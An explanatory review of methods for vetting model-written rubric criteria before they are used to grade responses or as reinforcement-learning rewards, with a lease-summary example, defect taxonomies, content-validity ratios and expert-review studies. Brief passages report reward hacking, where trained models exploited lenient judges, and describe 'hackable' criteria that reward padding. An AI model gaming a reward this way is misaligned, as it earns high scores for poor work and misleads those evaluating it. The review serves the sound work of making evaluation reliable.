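# Vetting model-written rubric criteria before they are used for grading or reward

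## What a rubric criterion is and how it can be wrong

A rubric is a list of criteria, usually weighted, that a person or a model uses to score a response to one task. Each criterion is usually a statement that the response either satisfies or does not, such as "names the drug" or "gives the date of the hearing". Rubrics come from education, where examiners use them to make their marking explicit. Language model developers adopted them for tasks that have no single correct answer for a program to check, such as medical advice, legal analysis and long reports. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, define a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria that are separate from one another and can be checked independently, though actual rubrics often don't meet that definition.

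Evaluators use rubric scores to compare models. Developers also use them as rewards in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which an algorithm adjusts a model to make its high-scoring responses more likely. An error in a rubric can therefore distort a ranking of models or train a model towards the wrong behaviour.

Writing good criteria is expensive. For HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria. Few projects can pay for that, and language models now do much of the writing. The model that writes the criteria is called the author model, and the model or person who decides whether a response satisfies each criterion is called the applying judge. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, write rubrics for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, mostly from a reference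 answer to each question. The rubrics contained some 305,000 criteria, which the researchers used directly as a training reward, with the smaller GPT-4o-mini as judge.

One of these questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. Its rubric has seven criteria. One, with a weight of 5, requires the response to recommend about 150 milliequivalents. Another, with a weight of 2, gives credit for saying what the patient's blood values indicate. The 150 figure comes from the reference answer, so if that answer is wrong, the criterion that requires the figure is wrong too.

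The usual score is the weighted share of satisfied criteria. If a rubric has k criteria with weights w₁ to wₖ, and v is 1 for a criterion that the judge marks as satisfied and 0 otherwise, then

score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Dividing by the total weight keeps the score between 0 and 1, however long the rubric is. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. They also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating, which trained better models but makes the effect of any one criterion harder to trace.

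Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, apply the same formula to patches, which are proposed changes to a program's code. They interpret a score of 0.8 as an estimate that the patch satisfies 80% of the rubric's requirements, counted by weight. The score is neither the probability that the patch works nor the percentage of the task completed.

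### Why the author and the judge are often different models

The main reason to separate rubric writing from grading is cost. In the coding study, an agent explores the software repository and writes one rubric per task, at a median cost of about 25 cents. A judge with no tools then reuses that rubric to score each patch for about half a cent.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) warns that a model which writes and applies a rubric in a single call tends to tailor the criteria to the behaviour it is grading. The paper's remedy is to write the rubric from the task alone, before the model sees any attempt.

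Small models can do the grading if the criteria are clear enough. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model with 1.7 billion parameters reached a weighted accuracy of 0.902 on individual criteria after training, though in a tightly controlled format. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics improved judges of every size and helped the smaller ones most.

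*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) makes the boldest case that the rubric matters more than the judge's ability. A frontier model extracted questions and rubrics from Taiwanese national examinations, and six cheaper model configurations graded answers to 24 of the questions. Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, while the choice of judge explained 0.2%. Using a more expensive judge made little difference to the scores.

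This is good evidence that a cheap judge can apply a sound standard, but much weaker evidence that a model can write one. Lin's author model worked from published examination materials, so for most questions it copied a standard that human examiners had already settled. Reliability did not measurably change when Lin removed the detailed criteria and kept the official answer, but it fell from 0.888 to 0.628 when Lin removed the official answer too. No human marker scored the answers, so the study measures consistency among judges and provides little evidence about whether an examiner would have agreed with them.

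If judges all apply whatever standard they receive in the same way, they will apply a wrong one just as consistently. Averaging over more judges will not remove the error, because it comes from the criterion. Scoring more responses will not remove it either, since every response to the task is scored against the same criterion. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each question at a time during training, so a single bad criterion would have affected all 16 scores.

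The content of the criteria can matter far more than the choice of judge. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) compares several rubrics on one set of reports. Judges passed from about 4% to about 96% of the correct reports, depending on what the rubric required. Changing the judge model moved the result by a few points in most settings.

Faults are common, at least when a small model writes the rubric. For *C2* (2026), the researchers read 80 rubrics by Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, without knowing which system had produced each one. They found at least one error in 52 of them, or 65%. Larger models may well write better rubrics, but Chen and colleagues cite a case in which GPT-4o judged less accurately with unvetted rubrics than with no rubric.

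### Six criteria for a lease

Suppose a tenant asks a model to summarize a short lease. The lease requires 60 days' notice, sets a deposit of 900 euros and bans pets. An author model writes six criteria, each with a weight of 1.

A good summary gives the tenant's 60-day notice period, the 900-euro deposit and the lease's ban on pets in three plain sentences. A bad one has neat headings and the right deposit, but it gives the notice period as 30 days and leaves out the ban on pets.

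| Criterion | Remark | Good summary | Bad summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 "states 60 days' notice" | Sound | 1 | 0 |
| C2 "is written in clear English" | Every response satisfies it | 1 | 1 |
| C3 "states 30 days' notice" | False | 0 | 1 |
| C4 "gives the deposit" | Sound | 1 | 1 |
| C5 "says how much the deposit is" | Duplicate of C4 | 1 | 1 |
| C6 "uses headings" | A matter of style | 0 | 1 |
| **Score** | | **4/6 = 0.67** | **5/6 = 0.83** |

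The bad summary wins, although the judge has made no mistake. Every verdict in the table is correct.

C3 is the most obviously harmful criterion, but deleting it alone leaves both summaries with 4 out of 5, because the bad summary's point for headings makes up for its wrong notice period. Deleting C6 as well gives the good summary 4/4 and the bad one 3/4. Merging C4 and C5, so that the deposit no longer counts twice, changes the scores to 3/3 and 2/3. No criterion covers the pet ban yet, so a summary that omitted it could still score full marks. Adding a criterion for the ban gives the good summary 4/4 and the bad one 2/4.

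C2 is a less clear case. It adds the same point to both scores, so it cannot distinguish the two responses, but that alone does not make it defective. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) points out that every attempt may happen to meet a necessary safety requirement. Whether C2 should stay depends on whether clear English matters to the tenant and whether a future response might lack it.

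A false criterion does more harm when the rubric is used for training. Under the original six criteria, a summary can score 6 out of 6 only by stating both 60 days' notice and 30 days' notice, preferably under a heading, so training on this score rewards a model for contradicting itself.

### A faulty criterion and a faulty verdict

Even a perfect rubric can give a wrong score if the judge misapplies it. Suppose the lease rubric has the four repaired criteria, and the good summary writes "sixty days" in words. A judge that accepts only figures marks C1 as unmet, and the score drops to 3/4. Now suppose the rubric contains the false criterion C3 in place of C1, and the judge applies it correctly. The good summary again scores 3/4, but a better judge would fix only the first score, because the second error is in the rubric.

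Gerek and colleagues call the two faults "item-sampling error" and "rating error". Item-sampling error is the gap between the rubric's criteria and the task's real requirements, including both omissions and criteria that do not belong. Rating error is the gap between the judge's verdicts and the truth about each criterion. In one of their cases, which isolates rating error, four patches made the same effective change to a default setting and no other change, but under one rubric three of them scored 0.76 and the fourth scored 0.24.

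*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) distinguishes over-acceptance, where the judge credits a criterion that a human considers unmet, from over-rejection, where it withholds credit that a human would give. The judge that insists on figures is over-rejecting. In training, over-acceptance can reinforce failures, whereas over-rejection may slow learning without rewarding failures. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes both errors in frontier models: they sometimes add requirements that the criterion does not contain, and sometimes accept partial evidence as full satisfaction.

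How often this happens depends on the judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from four training runs. Typical errors include crediting a two-part criterion when the response meets only one part, and accepting a response that is only on the right topic. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the trained model exploited such errors about seven times as much as with a stronger judge. Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. How often judges err also depends on the kind of criterion. In *RubricEval* (2026), which tests judges one criterion at a time, GPT-4o was right on only 61.3% of criteria about the order of things.

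Experiments can separate the two faults by holding one side fixed. *RubricBench* (2026) tested the same judge comparing responses with no rubric, with a rubric it wrote itself and with a human-written one, under identical settings. If the judge does better with the human rubric than with its own, the criteria account for the difference. Gerek and colleagues found that when the judge repeatedly scored the same patches under a fixed rubric, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.020. When the author model wrote a fresh rubric for the same task, the standard deviation was 0.081, about four times as large. The criteria were therefore the larger source of variation in that system, although stable scores may still be wrong.

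It can be hard to tell an ambiguous criterion from a judging error. Hasanbeig and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a column added to one sheet of a workbook, and the criterion "no other sheet is modified". One attempt restyles a header on another sheet. Some judges will count that as a modification and others won't, because the criterion's wording is ambiguous. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) combines ambiguous criteria and imperfect judging into a single error term, which simplifies the mathematics but leaves unclear whether the criterion or the judge needs fixing.

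A judge's error can also offset an error in the rubric. A judge that has read the lease might refuse to credit the bad summary for "30 days' notice" because the statement is untrue. That verdict misapplies C3 as written, but it lowers the bad summary's score to 4/6, the same as the good one's, and makes the false criterion harder to notice. Approving a rubric merely because its final scores look reasonable is therefore risky. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, recommends separately validating the rubric, its application to real scripts, and the whole grading process.

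Vetting a rubric means checking its criteria, and keeping, repairing or dropping them, before they are used for grading or reward. Every vetting method can be judged by which errors it catches and what human work it needs. A person with the lease at hand can spot the false notice period in seconds, but nobody can check 305,000 criteria that way. The missing pet ban is harder to spot, because none of the six criteria would prompt a reviewer to think of it. Gerek and colleagues note that reviewing existing criteria cannot reveal what a rubric left out. To measure omissions, experts would have to list the task's requirements independently, which brings back much of the work that the author model was supposed to save.

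## Reading the criteria for known kinds of defect

Reading a rubric next to the task takes less work than any other way of vetting it. A person or a model checks each criterion against a list of known defects and marks those that apply. Nobody has to produce or grade a response first, so the check can run as soon as the author model finishes the rubric.

*RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026), short for "rubric failure mode taxonomy", offers a detailed list of this kind. For the April 2026 version, one of two, three experts each annotated 85 rubrics, for 255 annotations in total. The rubrics came from five collections, two written by people and three by models. The experts began with free-form critiques, from which GPT-5.2 proposed an initial list of defects. They then applied the list to more rubrics, noted what it missed and revised it. They stopped after four rounds, when no new kind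 of defect turned up.

The April version lists eight failure modes. A later revision lists nine, because it separates criteria with the wrong objective from criteria that are too rigid, adds badly set weights, and drops a category called "low signal".

| Defect | Task | Faulty rubric | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Summarize a study | 10 points for being clear and detailed enough | Both |
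| Non-atomic | Summarize an article | One 10-point item for clarity, accuracy, completeness, brevity and appeal | Both |
| Ungrounded | Add up 30 invoices | "Totals are correct", with no totals supplied | Both |
| Off-target ("misaligned" in RIFT) | Write a haiku about winter | At least five academic citations | Both |
| Rigid | Write Python code to read a data file | Must use one particular library | Both (April: combined with off-target) |
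| Missing criteria | Write a 200-word email with a subject line | Points for tone and grammar only | Both |
| Redundant | Write an essay | Separate points for clear writing, clear prose and being easy to understand | Both |
| Hackable | Give a recommendation | Ten pros and ten cons, relevant or not | Both |
| Low signal | Return only a database query | Points for helpfulness and tone | April only |
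| Miscalibrated weighting | Advise whether to freeze a project for review | 5 points for the filename, 1 for the recommendation | Revision only |

The examples follow those of Qi and colleagues, except the rigid one. Qi and colleagues approve of a rubric because it leaves the choice of library open, and the rigid example reverses that rubric.

The annotation guidelines also define the limits of each defect. A subjective word is acceptable if the rubric adds an example or a rule for deciding. Two criteria are not redundant just because one depends on the other. For example, a file can be in the right format and still lack a required field. To test for redundancy, the reader removes one criterion and sees whether anything goes unchecked. To find missing criteria, the reader first lists what the task requires and then looks for a criterion that covers each requirement.

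### The lease criteria again

The six lease criteria contain several of these defects. C2, "is written in clear English", is subjective, and a rule such as "explains every legal term it uses" would fix it. C4 and C5 are redundant because they duplicate each other. C6, on headings, is off-target and easy to game, since adding a heading improves nothing else.

C4 is ungrounded, though it looked sound in the first reading. "Gives the deposit" does not include the amount, so a judge without the lease could credit a summary that wrongly puts the deposit at 500 euros. Whoever merges C4 with C5 should change the wording to "gives the deposit as 900 euros".

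C3, "states 30 days' notice", is off-target because it contains a false assumption about the lease. A reader without the lease can see that C1 and C3 contradict each other, but cannot tell which one to delete. The RIFT guidelines assign contradictions to the label "self-contradictory", but neither version of the list contains that label.

A reader who lists the terms of the lease before looking at the rubric will notice that the rubric omits the ban on pets. The method therefore finds every fault in this example, but only because the lease is short and the reader has it. Even a careful reading of the rubric on severe acidosis would not show whether 150 milliequivalents is the right dose.

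### How well people and models find these defects

In a final round of annotation for the April version, the experts agreed on 87% of labels. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, averaged 0.64. The experts agreed least, at 80%, on whether a rubric was off-target or rigid, because they had different thresholds for what counts as too strict.

Qi and colleagues then gave GPT-5.2 the list and its examples, had it label 50 rubrics, and compared its labels with the experts'. They report F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct (precision) with the share of real defects it flags (recall), on a scale from 0 to 1. The highest F1 was 0.86, for subjective criteria.

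That figure is less impressive than it looks, because most rubrics are subjective. The experts found subjectivity in 86.7% of the model-written rubrics and 52.6% of the human-written ones. If three fifths of the test rubrics came from models, as three of the five collections did, about 73% would be subjective. A program that flagged every rubric would then score about 0.84. The 0.75 for off-target or rigid criteria is more impressive, since flagging every rubric would score only about 0.54 there.

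The model did less well on missing criteria (0.69) and ungrounded ones (0.44). It scored 0 on hackable rubrics, although the experts agreed with each other on 93% of those labels. Hackable rubrics were rare, so the score of 0 is based on a handful of cases.

Model-written rubrics were more often non-atomic than human-written ones (60.0% vs. 26.3%) but less often off-target or rigid (20.0% vs. 63.2%). The collections cover different tasks, so authorship may not explain the whole difference, and a vague criterion is also hard to call wrong. Still, the most common faults in the model-written rubrics were in the wording, and these are the easiest to find by reading.

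Rubrics with more defects were more likely to lead a judge to disagree with human preferences, but the correlation was weak, at 0.16, so finding defects helps only a little in predicting how a rubric will perform.

*APTER* (2026), a method for training models on rubrics, uses a model to audit candidate criteria. Given a query and its criteria, the auditor looks for overlaps, names each criterion's defects, and marks each criterion as keep, modify or delete. This sorting covers only existing criteria, so it cannot catch omissions. The auditor must also delete filler criteria that fail to separate good responses from bad ones, but it sees no responses, so it has to guess which criteria those are.

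### Reliability, content validity and Lawshe's ratio

RIFT takes its main categories from the theory of educational and psychological testing. A criterion is reliable if repeated or independent applications of it give the same verdict. A set of criteria has content validity if it tests for what the task requires, in the right proportions. C3 is highly reliable, since any judge can see whether a summary says "30 days", but it has no content validity because the figure is wrong. C2 may well test for something that matters to the tenant, but two judges can easily disagree about whether the English is clear.

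Subjective, non-atomic and ungrounded criteria count as reliability failures. Off-target, rigid and missing criteria count as failures of content validity, as do badly set weights in the revision. Hackable and redundant criteria count as failures of "consequential validity", which concerns whether the scores are useful afterwards.

To measure content validity, the revision uses a ratio that the psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed in 1975. Each member of a panel says whether an item is essential. If the panel has N members and n of them call the item essential, the content validity ratio (CVR) is

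CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

The ratio is 1 if everyone calls the item essential, 0 if half do and −1 if nobody does. If four of five reviewers call C1 ("states 60 days' notice") essential, the ratio is (4 − 2.5) / 2.5 = 0.6.

A positive ratio can arise by luck, so Lawshe also published critical values, the lowest ratios that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time. Ayre and Scally (2014), in *Critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio*, note that the method behind the original values had never been published, and provide their own table. In *Development of a survey form through Delphi study about adverse events*, a medical study that uses their table, at least 10 of the 13 panel members must call an item essential, a ratio of 0.538.

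A panel of five needs a much higher ratio. If each member tossed a coin, four or more would call the item essential 19% of the time (6 cases out of 32), so a ratio of 0.6, which takes four votes, does not rule out chance. All five would do so about 3% of the time (1 case out of 32), so only a unanimous vote passes at the 5% level. Qi and colleagues use panels of five and treat a criterion as core whenever its ratio is above zero. That takes three votes, and coin tosses would produce at least three half of the time.

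### Checking the weights

A rubric can include all the right criteria and still weight them badly. The revision of RIFT compares each criterion's weight with its CVR, on the principle that criteria the panel considers essential should carry more weight.

It also calculates how much of the score a response keeps if it fails one core criterion and satisfies all the others. If the core criterion has weight w, the share it keeps is

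retained score = 1 − w / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

In the project freeze example, the faulty rubric gives 5 points each for the filename, one reported figure and clear headings, but only 1 point for the right recommendation. A memo that gets only the recommendation wrong scores 15 of 16 points, or 94%. The sound version gives 5 points for the recommendation, 3 for the figure and 1 for the filename, so the same memo scores 4 of 9 points, or 44%.

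Under the original lease rubric, a summary that fails only C1 scores 5/6, or 0.83, as the bad summary did. Under the repaired rubric, it scores 0.75. If the notice period matters most to the tenant, giving C1 a weight of 3 would lower the score to 0.5.

Qi and colleagues checked 48 expert-written rubrics against an "expert panel" of five personas, all played by GPT-5.5. Ten of the rubrics had their weights backwards, with more weight on the criteria that the panel considered less essential. A model wrote a one-line profile for each persona using only the task, not the rubric. For a review of emergency heart cases, the panel consisted of a medical director, a senior paramedic, a cardiologist, a compliance officer and a documentation auditor.

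The finding therefore means that a model disagreed with the human experts about what matters in 10 of their 48 rubrics. The model may be right about some of them, but only other specialists could settle that.

### Planting defects in expert rubrics

Qi and colleagues planted defects in rubrics to test whether measurements like CVR can identify them. They made 720 corrupted variants of 60 expert-written rubrics for tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. For most defects, a model rewrote a chosen share of the criteria. For example, it made a criterion hackable by replacing the real requirement with something easy to inflate, such as a keyword or a minimum length. A program made the deletions and weight changes.

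The researchers then compared each variant with the clean rubric it came from. The table gives the largest change for six of the defects when half of the criteria were corrupted. The effect size, Cohen's d, is the average change divided by its standard deviation, and a value above 0.8 conventionally counts as large.

| Planted defect | Largest change from the clean parent | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
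| Hackable | Lower average CVR | 2.83 |
| Rigid | Lower average CVR | 2.04 |
| Off-target | Lower average CVR | 1.85 |
| Non-atomic | 3.9 fewer criteria | 2.47 |
| Missing criteria | 7.3 fewer criteria | 2.30 |
| Redundant | 7.3 more criteria | 2.30 |

Subjective and ungrounded criteria slightly changed how relevant the panel considered the criteria, but changed little else. The largest effect of ungrounded criteria was 0.32, and it hardly grew as the researchers corrupted more of the rubric.

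A classifier that used the pattern of changes identified the planted defect in 75.0% of 480 variants. A model that only read the rubric and named the defect was right 56.7% of the time. The same model also reported a defect in 82% of the healthy rubrics.

Merging criteria raised their average relevance, with an effect size of 1.50, even though the merged criteria were worse. Qi and colleagues point out that selecting rubrics by average relevance can therefore favour bundled criteria.

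### Natural defects have no clean parent

A rubric newly written by a model has no defect-free original to compare it with. This matters most for missing, redundant and non-atomic criteria, which the experiment detects largely by counting. Comparison with the original shows when half of a rubric's criteria have been deleted, but without an original, a reader can't tell from the count alone whether a rubric with eight criteria should have had fifteen.

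The 75.0% and 56.7% are not a fair comparison of the classifier and the model that read the rubrics, because only the classifier had the parents for reference. How well the classifier would do without them is unknown.

Average CVR distinguishes defective variants from clean rubrics better than the counts do. A randomly chosen hackable variant had a lower average CVR than a randomly chosen clean rubric about 87% of the time, compared with 85% for rigid variants and 82% for off-target ones. A low average CVR is therefore a useful warning even without the parent rubric for comparison, at least when half of the criteria are bad.

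An author model may produce a rubric with one bad criterion among fifteen. The average CVR fell roughly in proportion to the share of hackable criteria. If that trend holds at low shares, one hackable criterion in fifteen would lower the average by about 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, and differences between tasks could easily hide a change that small. Checking each criterion's CVR separately makes more sense, although each value is noisy with five raters.

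Planted defects may also be easier to spot than natural ones. The model that wrote them had the definition of the defect in its instructions, so they may resemble textbook cases. Hackable criteria caused the largest fall in CVR when planted, but GPT-5.2 found none of the natural ones in the April study. This is only weak evidence that planted defects are easier to spot, because the two studies used different models and methods and there were few natural cases. A direct test would need a large set of model-written rubrics in which specialists had marked the real defects.

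Some of the alarms on the unaltered, supposedly healthy rubrics may also have been correct. Experts wrote these rubrics, but the experts in the April study judged 63.2% of human-written rubrics to be off-target or rigid, and the revision found backwards weights in 10 of 48. The 18% therefore shows that the model rarely approves a rubric, but it does not give a reliable false-alarm rate.

### Experts played by a model

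Much of the later RIFT work depends on whether simulated experts judge as real ones do. Qi and colleagues had three other models repeat the ratings for hackable, rigid and off-target variants, and all three defects again lowered the average CVR by a similar amount. The result therefore does not depend on GPT-5.5 alone, but this check compares models with other models, not with real experts.

Boone, Loban and colleagues (2026) compared simulated panels with real ones in *Synthetic Content Validation of Pediatric Trust Instruments Using Persona-Driven Large Language Models*. They were developing questionnaires rather than rubrics, and the questions were about trust between families and doctors in children's emergency and surgical care. Models played relatives, physicians and researchers, and rated each question's relevance from 1 to 9. Panels of three to seven people rated the same questions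 without seeing the models' ratings.

The human and model panels agreed on whether a question was relevant in 88.9% to 100% of cases. The first round took the people two weeks and the models two hours.

That is encouraging, but a vetting panel has to recognise bad items, and this study contained few. A study team had already selected the questions, and the human panels rated nearly all of them as relevant, so a panel that approved everything would also have agreed with the humans most of the time. The models gave higher average ratings than the humans in six of eight comparisons, although only one difference was statistically significant.

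The human reviewers also removed a question about the doctor's honesty because it duplicated one about transparency, although it had scored 0.97 and 0.94 out of 1 for relevance in the two rounds. Neither item-by-item ratings nor CVR can reveal a duplicate, so C4 and C5 in the lease rubric could both have a CVR of 1.0. Comparing the text of two criteria, or the verdicts they produce on real responses, is a better test.

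The members of simulated panels are also not independent. In the second round, the simulated panels agreed perfectly on three of four groups of questions, while kappa for the human panels ranged from 0.67 to 0.80. Boone and colleagues suggest that personas vary less because they share an underlying model. In RIFT, GPT-5.5 plays all five members, so a unanimous vote may reflect a single opinion. Lawshe's critical values assume independent votes, so they offer little protection against this.

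### Omissions that appear only in responses

Hasanbeig and colleagues argue that inspection cannot validate a rubric, because its defects show only when someone applies it to different attempts at the task. In their example, the task is to add a column of totals to a spreadsheet, and the rubric checks that the column exists, that the totals are right and that the other sheets are unchanged. One attempt uses formulas and another uses pasted numbers. Both get full marks, but only the formulas will update when the user changes a figure.

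A reader who lists the task's requirements first might still miss this one, because the user never mentioned it. The objection is right about requirements that people notice only when they see a response break them. It does not hold in general, since a reader with the lease can find every fault in the lease rubric without seeing any summaries.

Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, measured how much attention to wording helps by itself. They asked an author model for criteria that would be valid, distinguish better responses from worse ones, and lead different judges to the same verdict. The resulting scores differed only slightly more between responses, and only slightly less between judges, than scores from criteria written without these instructions. The share of 750 response pairs that judges ranked correctly rose from 48.07% to 48.44%.

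Selecting criteria only by how they scored a set of trial responses worked better on the first two measures, but 17.84% of the selected criteria failed a check of their meaning. Checking meaning first, then selecting from the remaining criteria by how they scored the responses, gave the best accuracy, 49.93%. The accuracies are all low and close together, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the two checks catch different faults than that either check makes a rubric good.

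### The human work that remains

A model can read a rubric in one call, and a panel of five personas needs only a few more, so it is practical to check all 40,000 rubrics in the study by Gunjal and colleagues.

If a model flagged 82% of sound rubrics, it would raise almost 33,000 false alarms on 40,000 sound rubrics, and a person who had to review each flag would save little time. Letting the model repair everything it flags avoids that review, but the model may then rewrite sound criteria too.

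Merging duplicates and splitting bundled criteria are the safest repairs to leave to a model, because a mistake there mostly changes how much a requirement counts. Deleting a criterion as off-target is riskier. Changing weights on the advice of simulated experts is also riskier until real specialists have rated the same criteria and broadly agreed with the simulated experts. Someone with the source material needs to check whether a dose or a notice period is correct, and in medicine or law that person is usually a specialist.

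## Expert review of a sample

Experts who read every rubric can repair each fault they notice, but this usually means keeping the number of tasks small. If they read a sample instead, they repair only the criteria in it, but they also learn roughly how many faults remain in the rest.

That estimate is useful only if it is made before the criteria are used. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) used a model to extract research goals and grading criteria from published papers, then used the criteria as a reward for training another model to write research plans. Machine-learning experts approved 84% of the extracted rubrics in a human study that took 225 hours, including the time spent comparing research plans. The researchers used expert judgement only in their final evaluation, which was too late to change the reward. Their machine-learning training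 set has 6,872 goals with 10 criteria each. If experts would also reject 16% of those criteria, about 11,000 doubtful criteria contributed to the reward.

### How a review works

The first step is to draw the sample at random from the finished collection, after any automatic filtering, because the result applies only to the collection sampled. The project should also decide in advance how many defects it will tolerate. Drawing whole rubrics is usually more practical than drawing single criteria, because the reviewer has to learn each task only once and can notice what a rubric leaves out.

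Reviewers need the task, the criteria and any source or reference answer. In *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* (2026), where the criteria are used to grade sets of retrieved documents, reviewers see all three. They rate each criterion on six-point scales for how well it distinguishes good sets from bad ones and how much the ranking would change without it. Both ratings require predicting scores, which a subject expert may not be especially good at.

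*ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025) asks reviewers questions that are closer to what a specialist knows. Reviewers estimate how many sentences an answer should spend on a criterion and how much the answer would suffer without them. They can also flag a criterion as hard to judge, unclear, empty or factually wrong, and any of these flags voids it. This separates criteria that are true but trivial from those that are false.

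The reviewer then keeps, modifies, splits, merges or deletes each criterion. Reviewers also need an "add" option. Without it, a reviewer of the lease rubric would have nowhere to record the missing ban on pets.

Finally, the reviewers have to settle their disagreements. In *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), a benchmark of medical consultations, three experts independently vote to keep or delete each criterion and can suggest changes. A criterion stays if two experts vote to keep it. The system then merges overlapping criteria and applies the suggested changes.

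The voting rule strongly affects how many good and bad criteria the panel removes. Suppose each of three experts independently recognises 70% of bad criteria and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. A majority vote then removes 78% of the bad criteria and 3% of the good ones. If a single vote were enough to delete a criterion, the panel would remove 97% of the bad ones but also 27% of the good ones, or about two out of every seven.

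When reviewers disagree about a fact, asking for a source is better than taking a vote, because two cardiologists who don't know the correct dose can outvote one who does. Voting is appropriate only for deciding how important a criterion is.

### What developers changed in 50 rubrics

*Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) records in detail how experts edited model-written rubrics. The study used 50 bugs that automatic tools had found in Google's code. For each bug, Gemini 2.5 Pro used the report and the accepted fix to draft a rubric for judging other fixes. One developer edited the draft and explained each edit, and a second developer checked the edits and explanations. Six of the paper's authors did the editing and checking.

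The experts changed 44 of the 50 drafts. To measure how much, the researchers counted the character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn each draft into its final version, and divided by the length of the draft. The median of this normalised edit distance was 0.14 and the maximum was 0.7, so no draft needed a complete rewrite.

A small edit can correct a serious fault. Changing "30" to "60" in lease criterion C3 would correct a false notice period by replacing one character, while deleting a long but harmless remark would produce a much larger edit distance. The developers' reasons for their edits are therefore more informative than edit distance, although one rubric can be counted under several reasons.

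| Reason for the edit | Rubrics |
|---|---|
| Remove requirements that a correct fix does not need | 31 |
| Accept correct fixes that differ from the reference fix | 10 |
| Correct factual errors and invented explanations | 9 |
| Clarify the scope of the fix | 6 |
| Make wording and format consistent | 5 |

Nearly a fifth of the drafts contained factual errors, even though the author model was given the correct reference fix. The fix also caused errors, because the model turned incidental details of it into requirements.

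Shi and colleagues then had a model judge 115 patches for 48 of the bugs, using either the draft or the edited rubrics. Its agreement with human verdicts (Cohen's kappa) was 0.38 with the draft rubrics and 0.57 with the edited ones. The reported precision and recall imply the following counts.

| | Draft rubrics | Edited rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Valid patches accepted, out of 44 | 29 | 41 |
| Invalid patches accepted, out of 71 | 19 | 22 |

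Almost all the benefit came from the judge rejecting fewer valid patches. It also accepted slightly more invalid ones than before. That may be a good trade for a benchmark that had been too strict, but it is less attractive for a training reward, where crediting bad work can reinforce it.

The comparison is also biased towards the edited rubrics, because the three people who decided which patches were valid used those same rubrics. Some of the higher agreement may only mean that the judge and the people were following the same text. If the editors had wrongly removed a requirement, both would have overlooked it.

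The developers deleted phrases such as "changes must be minimal" from the rubrics because they considered them too general. When people and the judge later applied the edited rubrics, unnecessary changes accounted for 9 of the 34 patches on which the human raters disagreed and 9 of the judge's 25 mistakes. Shi and colleagues now propose a universal rule against unnecessary changes, and suggest letting reviewers try a rubric on a varied set of patches before they approve it.

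### A model flags, an expert decides

In the patch study, developers read every draft in full. Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, instead used a model to direct the experts' attention. Their benchmark tests how well models understand office documents, and one part has 120 questions from 12 industries and 5,414 criteria, about 45 per question. People wrote these criteria, so the study shows how a review loop can work but not how well it repairs model-written drafts.

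A frontier model first checks each criterion against a list of defects and flags any it finds, with a short reason for each. An expert then decides whether to keep, modify, split, merge or delete each flagged criterion. An independent reviewer runs the model again on the revised rubric and resolves any remaining flags. Rubrics usually needed two or three rounds.

Many repairs add context the expert had left out. For example, "States downloads should be blocked" became a criterion about blocking access to sensitive documents from devices that don't comply with security rules. In another repair, an expert split a criterion that gave two reasons why carbon dioxide injection contributes little to carbon removal, so that a response could earn credit for either one.

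The list covers eight kinds of defect, including duplicates, ambiguity and criteria that only repeat the question, but not false or missing criteria. Leaving those out makes sense for this benchmark, since Shaik and colleagues found that human experts reliably gave correct answers but struggled to turn them into separate, unambiguous criteria. The omission would be a serious gap if the model writing the criteria invents facts. An expert who opens only flagged criteria would never see a false one that is clearly worded, and running the same model again would be unlikely to reveal it.

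A project that copies this loop for model-written criteria should therefore also have experts review a random sample of the criteria that the model did not flag. The number of defects in that sample shows how much the flagging misses.

*FinResearchBench II* (2026) uses models instead of experts for all the large-scale work. Models wrote 14,450 candidate criteria for 104 financial questions, based on ten reports per question. The researchers compared three human experts with a panel of three models on a sample of criteria, and concluded that the models agreed with the experts well enough to screen the full set.

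Experts review a small sample of the criteria to check the screening method. High overall agreement between the experts and the method can hide a failure to catch rare errors. If 1% of the criteria contain a false figure, a sample of 100 will contain one such criterion on average, and a panel of models that missed it could still agree with the experts on the other 99.

### How much work the reviews took

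Few of these studies record the reviewers' time, so it is difficult to compare their costs.

| Study | Reviewers | Material | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 6 developers | 50 rubrics | Not measured |
| Shaik and colleagues | 49 experts, including the writers | 5,414 criteria | Not reported |
| Yifei and colleagues | 31 annotators, nearly all doctoral students | A sample from 160,000 criteria | Paid at $25 an hour |
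| Goel and colleagues | Machine-learning experts | Extracted rubrics and research plans | 225 hours in total |

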